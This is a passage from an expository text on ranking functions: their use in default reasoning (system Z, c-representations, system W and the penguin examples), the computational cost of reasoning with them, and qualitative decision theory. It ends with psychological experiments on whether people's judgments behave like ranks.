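The car experiments started from known probabilities, but people often have only rules that hold normally, such as "birds fly". Someone who accepts this rule may not know what share of birds fly, or how that share differs for young, injured or red birds. Classical logic cannot express the rule either, because if all birds fly, all penguins are birds and no penguin flies, it follows that there are no penguins. Researchers in artificial intelligence call reasoning with such rules default reasoning, and they have used ranks for it more than for any other task.

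### Rules as constraints on ranks

A person accepts the rule "if A, then normally B" if A without B would surprise her more than A with B:

κ(A and not-B) > κ(A and B).

In other words, she believes B given A. Goldszmidt and Pearl treat each rule as a permanent constraint on a person's ranks. Consider three rules:

- Birds fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.

The Tweety ranks satisfy all three rules, since the person expects a bird to fly and a penguin to be a flightless bird. The rules are therefore consistent with the existence of penguins. But many other ranking functions satisfy them too, so a person who has only the rules needs some way to draw conclusions from them.

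### Conclusions that hold under every ranking function

The most cautious policy is to accept a conclusion only if it holds under every ranking function that satisfies the rules. This policy obeys six properties that Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor discussed in 1990, now known as the KLM properties or system P:

- A normally implies A.
- Logically equivalent conditions normally imply the same things.
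- If A normally implies B, it normally implies whatever follows from B.
- If A normally implies B and normally implies C, it normally implies "B and C".
- If A normally implies C and B normally implies C, then "A or B" normally implies C.
- If A normally implies B and normally implies C, then "A and B" normally implies C.

By the last property, if penguins are normally birds and normally do not fly, then penguins that are birds normally do not fly. The property does not let us add arbitrary conditions to a rule, so we cannot infer "birds that are penguins fly" from "birds fly".

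Theories of default reasoning based on ranks, infinitesimal probabilities, degrees of possibility and orderings of possibilities all lead to exactly these properties. Pearl found this agreement remarkable. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, show that it was almost inevitable. They start from a very general measure of plausibility, whose values need not be numbers, and require only that a proposition be at least as plausible as anything that implies it. They identify the further condition a measure must meet for the six properties to hold. They also prove that any reasonably varied collection of measures meeting this condition yields these properties and nothing more. A Lockean threshold below 1 does not meet the condition because it violates the property about "B and C". Leitgeb's stability rule violates the property about "A or B", as the cancelled train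 example showed.

The cautious policy is too weak to be very useful. It does not even allow us to infer "red birds fly" from "birds fly", because some ranking functions satisfy the rule even though red birds do not fly under them. Friedman and Halpern's result suggests that replacing ranks with another measure will not help as long as a conclusion has to hold under every measure that satisfies the rules. To draw bolder conclusions, a person has to choose a particular ranking function.

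### System Z

Pearl's system Z, published in 1990, uses the ranking function that gives every possibility the lowest rank the rules allow. Someone who reasons this way treats a possibility as unsurprising unless the rules require otherwise.

To find these ranks, she first sorts the rules into layers. A possibility breaks the rule "if A, then normally B" if A is true in it and B is false. A set of rules tolerates this rule if A and B are both true in some possibility that breaks no rule in the set. She proceeds as follows:

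1. Put every rule that the whole set tolerates into layer 0 and set it aside.
2. Put every rule that the remaining set tolerates into layer 1 and set it aside.
3. Continue in this way until no rules are left. If the remaining set tolerates none of its own rules, no ranking function satisfies all the original rules.

"Birds fly" goes into layer 0, because a flying bird that is not a penguin breaks none of the three rules. The other two rules fail this test, because a penguin that broke none of the three rules would have to be a bird that both flies and does not fly. Once "birds fly" is removed, a flightless penguin that is a bird confirms both remaining rules and breaks neither, so both go into layer 1.

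A possibility that breaks no rule gets rank 0. Any other possibility gets a rank one higher than the highest layer in which it breaks a rule:

| Possibility | Rules it breaks | Rank in system Z | Rank in the Tweety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, not penguin, flies | None | 0 | 0 |
| Bird, not penguin, does not fly | Birds fly | 1 | 2 |
| Bird and penguin, flies | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 4 |
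| Bird and penguin, does not fly | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, flies | None | 0 | 0 |
| Neither, does not fly | None | 0 | 0 |
| Penguin, not bird, flies | Penguins are birds, penguins do not fly | 2 | 11 |
| Penguin, not bird, does not fly | Penguins are birds | 2 | 8 |

These are the lowest ranks that any ranking function satisfying the rules can give. A possibility that breaks a rule must be more surprising than some possibility that confirms it, so its rank is at least 1. Every penguin breaks at least one of the three rules and so has rank at least 1. A possibility that breaks a rule about penguins must be more surprising than some penguin that confirms the rule, so its rank is at least 2.

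Given that Tweety is a penguin, flying has conditional rank 2 − 1 = 1, so the person believes that Tweety does not fly. She doesn't need to be told that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule, because the layers already put the more specific rule first. She also concludes that red birds fly, because no rule mentions color, so color doesn't affect the ranks.

Lehmann used a different method, rational closure, to reach the same conclusions as Pearl's system Z. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) notes that Pearl proposed system Z independently.

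The ranks do not preserve everything in the rules. Goldszmidt and Pearl give an example that amounts to comparing "birds fly" with "things that do not fly are not birds". Each rule on its own leads to rank 1 for a flightless bird and 0 for everything else. But the two rules differ in whether a person can later add "birds do not fly". The new rule contradicts the first, but she can accept it alongside the second by treating all birds as surprising. She therefore has to remember her rules as well as her ranks if she wants to add new ones later.

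### Why penguins lose their wings

A fourth rule, "birds have wings", would go into layer 0, because a flying bird with wings that is not a penguin breaks no rules. With this rule added, the person has no opinion on whether penguins have wings, even though penguins are unusual birds only in that they do not fly, so one would expect them to have wings. A flightless penguin with wings breaks only "birds fly", while a flightless penguin without wings also breaks "birds have wings". Both rules are in layer 0, and in system Z the rank depends only on the highest layer with a broken rule, so the two cases get the same rank.

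This is called the drowning problem, and it affects any group that is exceptional in some way. It can even affect unrelated subjects. Suppose a person's only rules are "birds fly" and "the shop is open", both in layer 0. If she learns that a certain bird does not fly, one rule in that layer is already broken. A closed shop would break the other without raising the rank any further, so she stops believing that the shop is open. The bird and the shop should be independent, so a flightless bird and a closed shop should together have rank 1 + 1 = 2, but system Z gives them rank 1.

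Attaching probabilities to the rules does not by itself solve the drowning problem, which remains when *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* extends system Z to rules about probabilities.

### A penalty for every broken rule

Gabriele Kern-Isberner's c-representations avoid the problem by giving each rule a penalty, a whole number of 0 or more. The rank of a possibility is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalties must be large enough for the resulting ranks to satisfy every rule.

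For the four bird rules, the smallest penalties are easy to find. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" each need a penalty of at least 1, because some birds break no rules and a bird that breaks one of these two must be more surprising. A penguin always breaks some rule, and the least surprising penguin is a flightless bird with wings, which has rank 1. Breaking "penguins are birds" or "penguins do not fly" must therefore cost at least 2. In the order birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly and birds have wings, the penalties are 1, 2, 2 and 1. They give the following ranks to penguins that are birds:

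| Penguin | Rules it breaks | System Z | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not fly, has wings | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Does not fly, has no wings | Birds fly, birds have wings | 1 | 2 |
| Flies, has wings | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 2 |
| Flies, has no wings | Penguins do not fly, birds have wings | 2 | 3 |

A penguin without wings is now more surprising than one with wings, so the person believes with firmness 1 that penguins have wings. The three policies compare as follows:

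| Question | Every ranking function | System Z | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do penguins that are birds fly? | No | No | No |
| Do red birds fly? | Undecided | Yes | Yes |
| Do penguins have wings? | Undecided | Undecided | Yes |
| Do birds without wings fly? | Undecided | Undecided | Yes |

The last answer is doubtful. Someone who knows what wings are for would not expect a wingless bird to fly, but the four rules do not connect wings with flight, so the two are independent under the penalties.

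*A Constraint Logic Programming Approach for Computing Ordinal Conditional Functions* (Beierle, Kern-Isberner and Södler, 2011) adds the rule "kiwis are birds" and shows that kiwis inherit wings. The resulting ranks also imply, falsely, that kiwis fly. Adding the rule "kiwis do not fly" corrects this mistake. With penalties, a person who accepts this rule can still believe that kiwis have wings, but under system Z she would lose that belief.

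Unlike the lowest ranks in system Z, the smallest penalties are not always unique. Beierle and colleagues give the example of three rules: birds fly, birds are animals, and flying birds are animals. The penalties (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both satisfy the rules and have the same total. With (1, 1, 0), a flightless bird is less surprising if it is an animal, so the person believes that flightless birds are animals, whereas with (1, 0, 1) she has no opinion on whether they are.

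She can avoid this arbitrary choice by accepting only what holds under every c-representation, but that requires much more work. Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, report that with n rules she may have to consider penalties as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹. For 30 rules, that is more than 500 million.

Their alternative, system W, uses no penalties. It keeps the layers of system Z but compares which rules two possibilities break, starting with the highest layer. In the first layer where the broken rules differ, one possibility is preferable if the other breaks all the same rules and at least one more. A flightless penguin with wings is therefore preferable to one without. Komo and Beierle prove that system W supports every conclusion of system Z and every conclusion that holds under all c-representations, and they describe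 it as being as tractable as system Z. *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (2022) shows that it also keeps subjects separate when they share no vocabulary, as the example of the bird and the shop requires. However, system W leaves some possibilities incomparable, so it does not provide ranks or any other measure of how firmly a person should believe a conclusion.

*Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics* (Kern-Isberner and Spohn, 2024) treats reasoning from rules as a special case of belief revision. A person with no opinions starts with rank 0 everywhere and adds the penalties for her rules. Someone who already has ranks adds the penalties to those, then subtracts a constant to bring the lowest rank back to 0. A plain belief in A counts as the rule "normally A", so adding its penalty to all the not-A-possibilities is the same as L-conditioning on A.

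### Rules of different strength

Some rules allow fewer exceptions than others. Goldszmidt and Pearl's system Z+ lets the author of a rule give it a strength δ, a whole number of 0 or more:

κ(A and not-B) > κ(A and B) + δ.

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary constraint. Strengths can resolve conflicts that system Z leaves open. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists with strength 2, and Republicans are normally not pacifists with strength 1. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The possibility that he was a pacifist has rank 2, because it violates the rule about Republicans. The possibility that he was not has rank 3, because it violates the rule about Quakers. A person with these rules therefore believes with firmness 1 that Nixon was a pacifist. If the two strengths were equal, she would have no opinion on whether he was.

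A general rule cannot override a more specific one that conflicts with it, whatever their strengths. If "birds fly" has strength 10 and "penguins do not fly" has strength 0, the system assigns them priorities of 10 and 11, so it still concludes that penguins do not fly. Changing the strengths also cannot make a consistent set of rules inconsistent, so the person writing the rules can adjust strengths without checking the whole set for contradictions again.

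System Z+ can also recover the conclusion that penguins have wings if "birds have wings" is stronger than "birds fly". Goldszmidt and Pearl find this unsatisfactory because, whatever the strengths, the person can conclude that penguins have wings or that wingless birds fly, but never both. A possibility's rank still depends only on the highest-priority rule it breaks, so changing the strengths only changes which of the other broken rules have no effect.

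### Networks of ranks

Rules about causes raise another difficulty. In an example from Goldszmidt and Pearl, one rule is that the car starts if someone turns the key, and another is that it does not start if someone turns the key and the battery is dead. System Z gives a dead battery conditional rank 0 if nobody turns the key and 1 if someone does. Turning the key would then be a reason to believe that the battery is fine, although neither rule was meant to connect the two.

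A network of ranks prevents this. It is a belief network whose tables contain conditional ranks instead of probabilities. The rank of a possibility is the sum of these conditional ranks:

κ(w) = Σᵢ κ(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the value that variable i has in w. In the car example, no arrow connects the key and the battery, so they are independent. The rules then require a dead battery to have rank 1 whether or not anyone turns the key.

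Now add the rule that leaving the headlights on for 12 hours drains the battery. Someone has left them on and then turns the key. The table shows the conditional ranks given both facts, using the lowest ranks in the network that satisfy the rules:

| Outcome | System Z | Network of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Battery dead, car does not start | 0 | 0 |
| Battery fine, car starts | 0 | 1 |
| Battery dead, car starts | 1 | 1 |
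| Battery fine, car does not start | 0 | 2 |

With the network, the driver concludes that the battery is dead and the car will not start, whereas with system Z she has no opinion on either question.

Networks can also represent the difference between observing an event and causing it. Suppose leaving the headlights on has rank 1, and a dead battery has rank 0 if they were left on and 1 if they were not. If the driver finds the battery dead, the headlights may have been left on or the battery may have died for another reason. Both explanations have total rank 1, so she no longer disbelieves that the headlights were left on. If she instead knows that someone drained the battery on purpose, its usual causes are irrelevant, so she removes the battery's own term from the sum, and leaving the headlights on keeps rank 1.

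Rules alone do not always determine the lowest ranks in a network. Suppose watering normally makes a plant grow and frost normally stops it from growing. If watering and frost are independent and neither is surprising (both have rank 0), then the two together also have rank 0. In that case, either growth or no growth must also have rank 0, and each would break one of the rules. So either watering or frost must be surprising, but the rules do not determine which.

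### The cost of computing with ranks

Twenty yes-or-no questions produce more than a million possibilities, so listing them all with their ranks becomes impractical as questions are added. System Z works with the rules instead. Its basic step is a satisfiability test, which checks whether some possibility makes every statement on a list true.

Sorting n rules into layers takes on the order of n² such tests, since there are at most n rounds with at most n tests each. With 100 rules, the program needs at most 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests, and it only has to sort the rules once. The rank of a proposition A is the lowest number i for which A is compatible with all the rules in layer i and above. "Penguin" is incompatible with the full set of bird rules but compatible with those in layer 1, so it has rank 1. The program can find i by repeatedly halving the range of layers, which takes on the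 order of log n tests, or about seven for 100 layers. To check whether A normally implies B, it compares the ranks of "A and B" and "A and not-B".

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Conclusions under every ranking function | On the order of n² tests for each question |
| System Z | On the order of n² tests once, then log n for each question |
| System Z+ | On the order of n² log n tests once, then log n for each question |

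Goldszmidt and Pearl had conjectured that ordering rules of different strength in system Z+ would take an exponential number of tests, but they later showed in *Reasoning with Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (1992) that it takes fewer.

Each test can itself be slow, because satisfiability is NP-complete and no known method solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Horn rules, however, can be tested in polynomial time. In a Horn rule, the condition is one fact or several joined by "and", and the conclusion is a single fact or its denial. All four bird rules are Horn rules, but "pets are normally cats or dogs" is not.

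Outside such special cases, inference with ranks is in general NP-hard. A proposition has a finite rank in system Z exactly if some possibility makes it true, so a program that could quickly compute the rank of any proposition could also quickly solve every satisfiability problem. Inference in networks is also hard, because one can turn a satisfiability problem into a network by giving both values of every basic variable rank 0 and adding a variable for each condition to be met. All the conditions can hold together at rank 0 only if the problem has a solution.

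Ranks make the arithmetic simpler, and Goldszmidt and Pearl report that a fast algorithm for probabilities in networks without loops also works for ranks. That algorithm is already fast for probabilities, so the gain is modest. In networks with many loops, a program that uses ranks has to find only the least surprising possibility rather than add up the probabilities of all of them, but even this can take exponential time.

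Penalties bring back some of the computational difficulty that system Z avoids. An older method based on maximum entropy also adds up a weight for each broken rule, so it can infer that penguins have wings because they are birds. Its calculations are NP-hard even for Horn rules.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent research extends these methods to richer languages. Description logics, which computer scientists use to organise knowledge in fields such as medicine, can state rules about many individuals and their relations. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (Leisegang, Casini and Meyer, 2025) applies penalties to such a logic by counting a rule's penalty once for every individual that breaks it, so two wingless birds are more surprising than one.

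They compare this with a method for databases that contain contradictions. Each statement has a weight, and a possibility scores worse the more often it violates heavily weighted statements. They show that for every c-representation, some set of weights orders the possibilities in the same way. The converse holds only under certain conditions, because the penalties in a c-representation must make the rules hold, whereas weights can be any numbers. For example, if every bird rule had weight 1, a flying penguin would score no worse than a flightless one, so "penguins do not fly" would not hold.

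Other researchers limit the language to keep the computations manageable. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026) uses DL-Lite, a simple description logic designed for querying databases. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) implements rational closure in answer set programming, where the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver searches for one.

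Ranks of this kind also appear in work on obligations and on differing viewpoints. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026) uses Lehmann's 1995 ordering, which compares possibilities by the rules they break in each layer, starting with the most specific. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) defines default conclusions through ranking functions and extends them to a logic in which different standpoints can have different rules.

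Theories of belief change are still difficult to turn into working systems. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case and that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain a person's ordering of beliefs from users or data. System Z helps with the second problem by deriving the ordering from rules, but someone still has to supply the rules.

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) apply graded belief to groups. They pool the members' beliefs, add up the strengths when several members believe the same thing, and measure how implausible a possibility is by the total strength of the beliefs it contradicts. In their example, a committee agrees that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Suppose each of the four members holds this criterion with strength 3, Ann believes with strength 2 that the idea is innovative,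 and Bob believes with strength 4 that the team is strong. The committee then concludes that the project deserves funding. The least implausible way for this conclusion to be wrong is for Ann to be mistaken, so it has firmness 2.

Cath believes with strength 1 that the idea is not innovative, and John believes with strength 2 that the team is not strong. They conclude that the project does not deserve funding, and they can be wrong only if both are mistaken or the criterion is. Their conclusion therefore has strength 1 + 2 = 3, although their individual opinions are weaker than Ann's and Bob's. This calculation assumes that the members formed their opinions independently and measure strength in the same unit.

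## Choosing actions with ranks

People need beliefs in order to act, and ranks are harder to use in decisions than in reasoning. Standard decision theory tells a person to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a, this is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w),

where U(w) measures how good possibility w would be for her, and the sum runs over all the possibilities.

Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.001. The fault would cause a loss of 10,000, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so the owner should pay.

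At ε = 0.1, the fault has rank 3. The owner cannot use this rank as a weight, because more surprising outcomes have higher ranks but should count for less. The owner also cannot sum over the possibilities, because the minimum rule keeps only the least surprising one.

She could ignore the degrees and act on her plain beliefs. She believes the machine has no fault, so she would save the 1, even if the loss were ten million. If she raised her threshold for belief to 3, she would take the fault seriously, but also every other possibility up to rank 3, however little harm it would do. If she instead prepared for the worst outcome she had not ruled out, she would pay for protection against almost anything. To avoid these extremes, she has to weigh how surprising a loss would be against how large it is.

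### Orders of magnitude for losses

If ranks stand for orders of magnitude of probability, an agent can round losses in the same way. A loss of order m is roughly 1/εᵐ, so at ε = 0.1 a loss of 1,000 has order 3 and a loss of 10,000 has order 4. Multiplying a probability of εᵏ by a loss of 1/εᵐ gives an expected loss of order m − k. If several losses are possible, the highest m − k gives the order of the total expected loss.

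For a fault of rank 3 and a precaution that costs about 1, which is a cost of order 0, this gives:

| Loss | Order of the loss | Expected loss | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | About 0.1 | No |
| 1,000 | 3 | About 1 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 4 | About 10 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 5 | About 100 | Yes |

With a loss of 1,000, the two sides have the same order, and ranks cannot decide between them.

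When the expected loss and the cost of the precaution differ by one order, we can be sure which is larger only if ε is infinitesimal. At ε = 0.1, a fault of rank 3 could have a probability of 0.0002, and a precaution with a cost of order 0 could cost 5. If the fault costs 10,000, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the cost of the precaution. A difference of two orders is enough, because a loss of at least 100,000 with a probability above 0.0001 gives an expected loss above 10, which is more than any cost of order 0.

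### What a person ought to do

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, used this kind of calculation to explain sentences such as "If it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". On his account, a person ought to do A if, given what she has observed, the expected utility of doing A is much higher than that of not doing it, by a factor of at least 1/ε.

Pearl scores a gain of order i as +i, a loss of order i as −i, and anything of ordinary size as 0. For each action, let n⁺ be the highest value of i − κ among the possible gains and n⁻ the highest among the possible losses, replacing either with 0 if it is negative. He rates the action as n⁺ − n⁻, or as "ambiguous" if the two are equal and positive.

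Wilson showed that this formula needs correcting. If a gain of order 4 and a loss of order 3 are both unsurprising, the formula gives the action a rating of 1. But the loss is negligible beside the gain when ε is very small, so the rating should be 4. The corrected rating is the larger of n⁺ and n⁻, with a minus sign if n⁻ is larger.

For the machine with a possible loss of 10,000, doing nothing has a rating of −1 and paying for the precaution has a rating of 0, so the owner ought to pay. If the possible loss is 1,000, both options have a rating of 0, so she is not obliged to pay.

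In Pearl's example, rain is unsurprising on a cloudy day and has rank 1 on a clear one. Being caught in the rain without an umbrella scores −1. On a cloudy day, leaving the umbrella to chance has a rating of −1 and taking it has a rating of 0, so a person ought to take it. On a clear day, the surprise of rain offsets the discomfort, so the advice no longer holds. By the same calculation, someone without an umbrella ought to stop the rain. Pearl therefore also requires a causal network to show what a person's actions can change.

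A rating is ambiguous if, for example, an investment could gain or lose 10,000 and neither outcome would be surprising. Pearl suggests treating such cases as losses, since people often say "ought" to steer others away from them, but he accepts other attitudes to risk.

His scale is also too coarse near zero. Suppose a loss of 1,000 euros has rank 4 and a precaution costs 0.01 euros. The expected loss is about 0.1 euros, ten times the cost, but both options are rated 0. If the person counts in cents, the loss is 100,000 and the cost is 1, and under the theory she should now pay. The recommended choice can therefore depend on the unit of money.

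Wilson's own calculus avoids this problem by allowing orders below zero. It also records the size of an ambiguity. At ε = 0.1, an option that might gain or lose about 100 is clearly better than one that is sure to lose about 100,000. Pearl's theory cannot compare them because the first option is classed only as "ambiguous", with no record of how much is at stake. Wilson proved that his calculus ranks one option above another exactly when all probabilities and utilities with the given orders give it the higher expected utility, as long as ε is small enough.

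### Measuring utilities with ranks

Orders of magnitude still require a person to place her gains and losses on a numerical scale. In *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, Giang and Shenoy (2000) instead derive utilities from her preferences among lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done, but assign each prize a rank rather than a probability.

They assume that the person can compare any two lotteries, has transitive preferences, and can swap equally good lotteries for one another. She uses Spohn's rules to calculate the ranks in lotteries with several stages. She considers each prize as good as some lottery between the best and the worst prize, and among such lotteries she prefers the one with the higher two-sided rank for the best prize.

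These assumptions give every lottery a unique utility, written as a pair (x, y). The numbers x and y are the ranks of the best and the worst prize in the equivalent lottery between those two, so at least one of them is 0. The utility of a lottery whose prizes oᵢ have ranks δᵢ is

U = minᵢ {δᵢ + U(oᵢ)},

where one adds δᵢ to both numbers in the pair and takes the minimum of each separately. Higher values of y − x are better.

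For the owner of the machine, the best outcome is to pay nothing and lose nothing, and the worst is to lose 10,000. Doing nothing has utility (0, 3). Paying for the precaution has utility (0, c), where c is how firmly she would have to expect the best outcome in a gamble between the best and worst outcomes for it to be as good as paying. She should pay if c is greater than 3, but she has to supply c herself. If she considers a cost of 1 as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000, then c is 4 at ε = 0.1, and she pays. If the loss is 1,000, c is 3 by the same reasoning, and she is indifferent. Wilson's calculus leaves this case undecided, whereas Giang and Shenoy assume that she can always compare two options, so they have to treat a tie as indifference.

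Two options can also tie even though one is worse. Suppose a lottery offers one prize with utility (0, 5) and another with utility (0, 3), and a person expects to get the better one. If the worse prize has rank 2, the lottery has utility (0, 5), the same as getting the better prize for certain. Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale loses such distinctions.

Giang and Shenoy illustrate the theory with a woman building a house in an earthquake zone. She expects an earthquake of intensity 4 on a scale that runs to 12, and weaker or stronger ones would surprise her to different degrees. She gives intensity 3 the neutral utility (0, 0) and intensity 4 the utility (2, 0). Her prospects as a whole have a utility of (1, 0), which lies between the two, and they conclude that her house should be able to withstand intensity 4.

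The calculation shows only how bad her prospects are, so the conclusion does not follow from it. To choose a house, she would have to compare the cost of each design with the damage it would still allow. Her utilities are also strange if one reads ranks as orders of magnitude. At ε = 0.1, the value (2, 0) makes an earthquake that rattles doors and breaks dishes as bad as a 99% chance of complete destruction. Giang and Shenoy do not claim the example is realistic, but it shows how hard it can be to judge what these utilities imply.

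### A choice between two jobs

In his 2017 paper, Spohn adopts Giang and Shenoy's theory and applies it to an academic with a secure job who is offered a more exciting one. If she does well in the new job, she will get tenure after five years; otherwise, she will have to look for work again. Suppose her present job has utility (0, 0), halfway between these two outcomes. She should accept the offer if she believes she will get tenure and decline it if she believes she won't. Standard decision theory would lead to similar choices.

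Her present employer then offers her a chance of promotion with utility (0, x). If the promotion falls through, she keeps the job she has. By Spohn's rule, she should accept the new job if and only if

τ(tenure) > min{x, τ(promotion)}.

Suppose x is 2 and she believes with firmness 3 that she will get the promotion. She should leave if she believes with firmness 3 that she will get tenure, but stay if that firmness is only 1. Greater confidence in the promotion would make no difference, because its utility of 2 is already smaller than the firmness of 3. By contrast, the expected utility of staying would keep rising with the probability of promotion.

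Spohn's rule works only if she does not disbelieve that she will get the promotion. Suppose τ(promotion) is −2 and τ(tenure) is −1. Under the rule, she should leave, since −1 is greater than −2. But if she stays, she expects at worst to keep her present job, so in the full calculation staying has a utility of (0, 0) and leaving has a utility of (1, 0), which means she should stay. Replacing a negative τ(promotion) with 0 corrects the rule.

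Spohn finds the advice about the promotion plausible, but admits that the theory may give quite implausible advice in other cases. He suggests that standard decision theory may have shaped people's intuitions too strongly for them to judge. He also regrets that nobody has developed the theory much further. For example, it is unclear how game theory would work with ranks when players choose their moves at random. Some other alternatives to probability can at least explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urn. Go and Anderson found that this pattern was much weaker when people gave ranks. Spohn bases his case for ranks on what they contribute to the theory of belief, and he sees the gaps in decision theory as a reason for more work.

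### How much a tie can hide

Marinescu and Wilson (2011), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, measured what people lose when they choose among options that ranks cannot distinguish. In one example, a prospector can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill for oil. The best plan is to pay for the test and drill only if the result is encouraging, which has an expected value of 42.75. At ε = 0.1, this plan ties with drilling without a test, which has an expected value of 20. The cost of the test and the loss of 70 from a dry well both have order 1, so they are treated as negligible beside the gain of 200 from a rich well. At ε = 0.001, all 128 possible plans tie.

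They also generated random decision problems and sampled 100 of the tied plans for each. When the problems included only gains, the median plan was typically less than 10% worse than the best possible plan at ε = 0.5, but its error was considerably larger at ε = 0.05 and 0.005. The best plan in the sample was nearly optimal at every ε in these problems, so the tied set contained a good plan, but ranks gave no way of finding it. When the problems included both gains and losses, the errors ranged over two or three orders of magnitude, especially at the two smaller values of ε.

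### Are everyday stakes low enough?

Goldszmidt and Pearl defend the coarse scale by arguing that most everyday decisions have relatively low payoffs, so orders of magnitude may be precise enough. This is reasonable for a single choice with small stakes. In the undecided case above, the fault has rank 3, the loss is 1,000 and the precaution costs 1. The true expected loss lies between 0.1 and 1, so paying for the precaution wastes at most 0.9, which is probably less than it would cost to find out the exact probability.

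The same imprecision becomes expensive when the possible loss is very large. Suppose a fault of rank 3 would cost a billion and a safety system costs 500,000. The expected loss has order 9 − 3 = 6 and the cost has order 5, so the system is worth buying under the rule. This is right if the probability of the fault is 0.001, because the expected loss is then a million. If the probability is 0.0002, the expected loss is 200,000, and buying the system wastes 300,000. Both probabilities have rank 3, so the buyer needs a more precise estimate of the probability than its rank.

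A routine decision can also have high stakes. Suppose a driver has a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, a seat belt would prevent her death, and she values her life at ten million units. Wearing the belt is then worth 1 unit per trip, far more than the trouble of fastening it. If she acted only on her plain belief that she will arrive safely, she would not fasten the belt.

Ranks can mislead the owner even when the stakes are small, if there are many risks. Suppose that each of the earlier machine's two hundred exclusive faults, which have probability 0.001 each, would cause a loss of 1,000, and that one precaution costing 10 would prevent them all. The expected loss is 200, twenty times the cost of the precaution. But the faults together still have rank 3, so the owner estimates the expected loss at about 1 and turns the precaution down. Small mistakes also add up over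 repeated decisions. A company that wastes 0.9 on each of 10,000 machines loses 9,000.

Long plans have the same problem. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) explains that a program can find a plan with the best order-of-magnitude value by working backwards from the last choice. But Bonet and Pearl (2002), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, point out that this value usually fails to distinguish between plans, because adding up orders of magnitude does not increase them. If orders are measured in powers of an infinitesimal ε, a hundred steps with a loss of 1 each have the same order as a single step.

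One method converts ranks into probabilities written in powers of a small number ε, so that a program can add up costs and compare plans in the usual way. For example, if five possibilities have ranks 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5, the first two get probability (1 − ε − ε⁵)/2 each, the next two (ε − ε⁵)/2 each, and the last 2ε⁵. But this method gives possibilities of equal rank equal probabilities, which the person never judged them to have. If she divides one of the two rank-0 possibilities into two parts that also have rank 0, the other's probability falls from about a half to about a third, and a different plan may come out best.

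## Whether people's judgments behave like ranks

Ranking theory sets out how people ought to believe, so people who break its laws do not refute it, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. But anyone who wants to ask people for ranks needs to know whether people can provide them and whether their answers obey the laws.

When Kern-Isberner and colleagues reviewed the psychological research, they found experiments on possibility theory, which is mathematically equivalent, but no direct test of ranks. Go and Anderson have since run six experiments with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada:

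| Experiment | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168, online | Rank everyday possibilities |
| 2 | 63, in the laboratory | The same |
| 3 | 200, online | Rank possibilities and their negations |
| 4 | 201, mostly online | Learn opponents' habits in a game, then give ranks and probabilities |
| 5 | 209, online | Rank draws from Ellsberg's urn |
| 6 | 290, online | Rank the draws, then bet on them |

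### Can people give ranks?

In the first two experiments, students rated how surprised they would be by various possibilities, using 0 for "not surprising", higher whole numbers for more surprising possibilities and infinity for "impossible". One set of questions was about a lifelong resident of Quebec who speaks only one language. Others were about September temperatures in Boston and the music that Tom, a co-worker who loves his cowboy hat, would sing along to at a karaoke party.

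The answers made sense. The median rank was 0 for a Quebecer who speaks only French and 1 for one who speaks only English. For one who speaks only Urdu, it was 10 online and 7 in the laboratory. The most common difficulty rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most students had no view on whether degrees of belief would be easier to give than degrees of disbelief.

Go and Anderson call the ranks reliable because the two groups gave similar medians. Similar medians show that the groups agree, but not that a person would give the same ranks a week later. Individuals also differed widely on rare events. For example, the middle half of the answers for a high temperature between 41 and 50°C spanned 94 ranks.

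The students also gave probabilities, first by filling a grid of 100 cards with possible outcomes and later as percentages. Less probable outcomes tended to have higher ranks, but the relationship was loose. *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, an earlier paper by Go and Anderson on most of these experiments, reported that ranks were related to the logarithms of probabilities. In their 2026 paper, they found little support for this outside the game. A logarithmic curve explained about 4% of the variation in the first experiment and fit worse than a flat line in the second.

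This is weak evidence against a logarithmic relationship, because fitting one curve to everybody's answers assumes that everybody uses the same unit. Some students used a scale from 0 to 10 and others used one from 0 to 100, so the pooled answers would scatter even if each person's ranks were exact logarithms of her probabilities. Go and Anderson also compressed the ranks before fitting the curve, using a function that is close to a logarithm for large numbers.

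### Disbelieving both sides of a lottery

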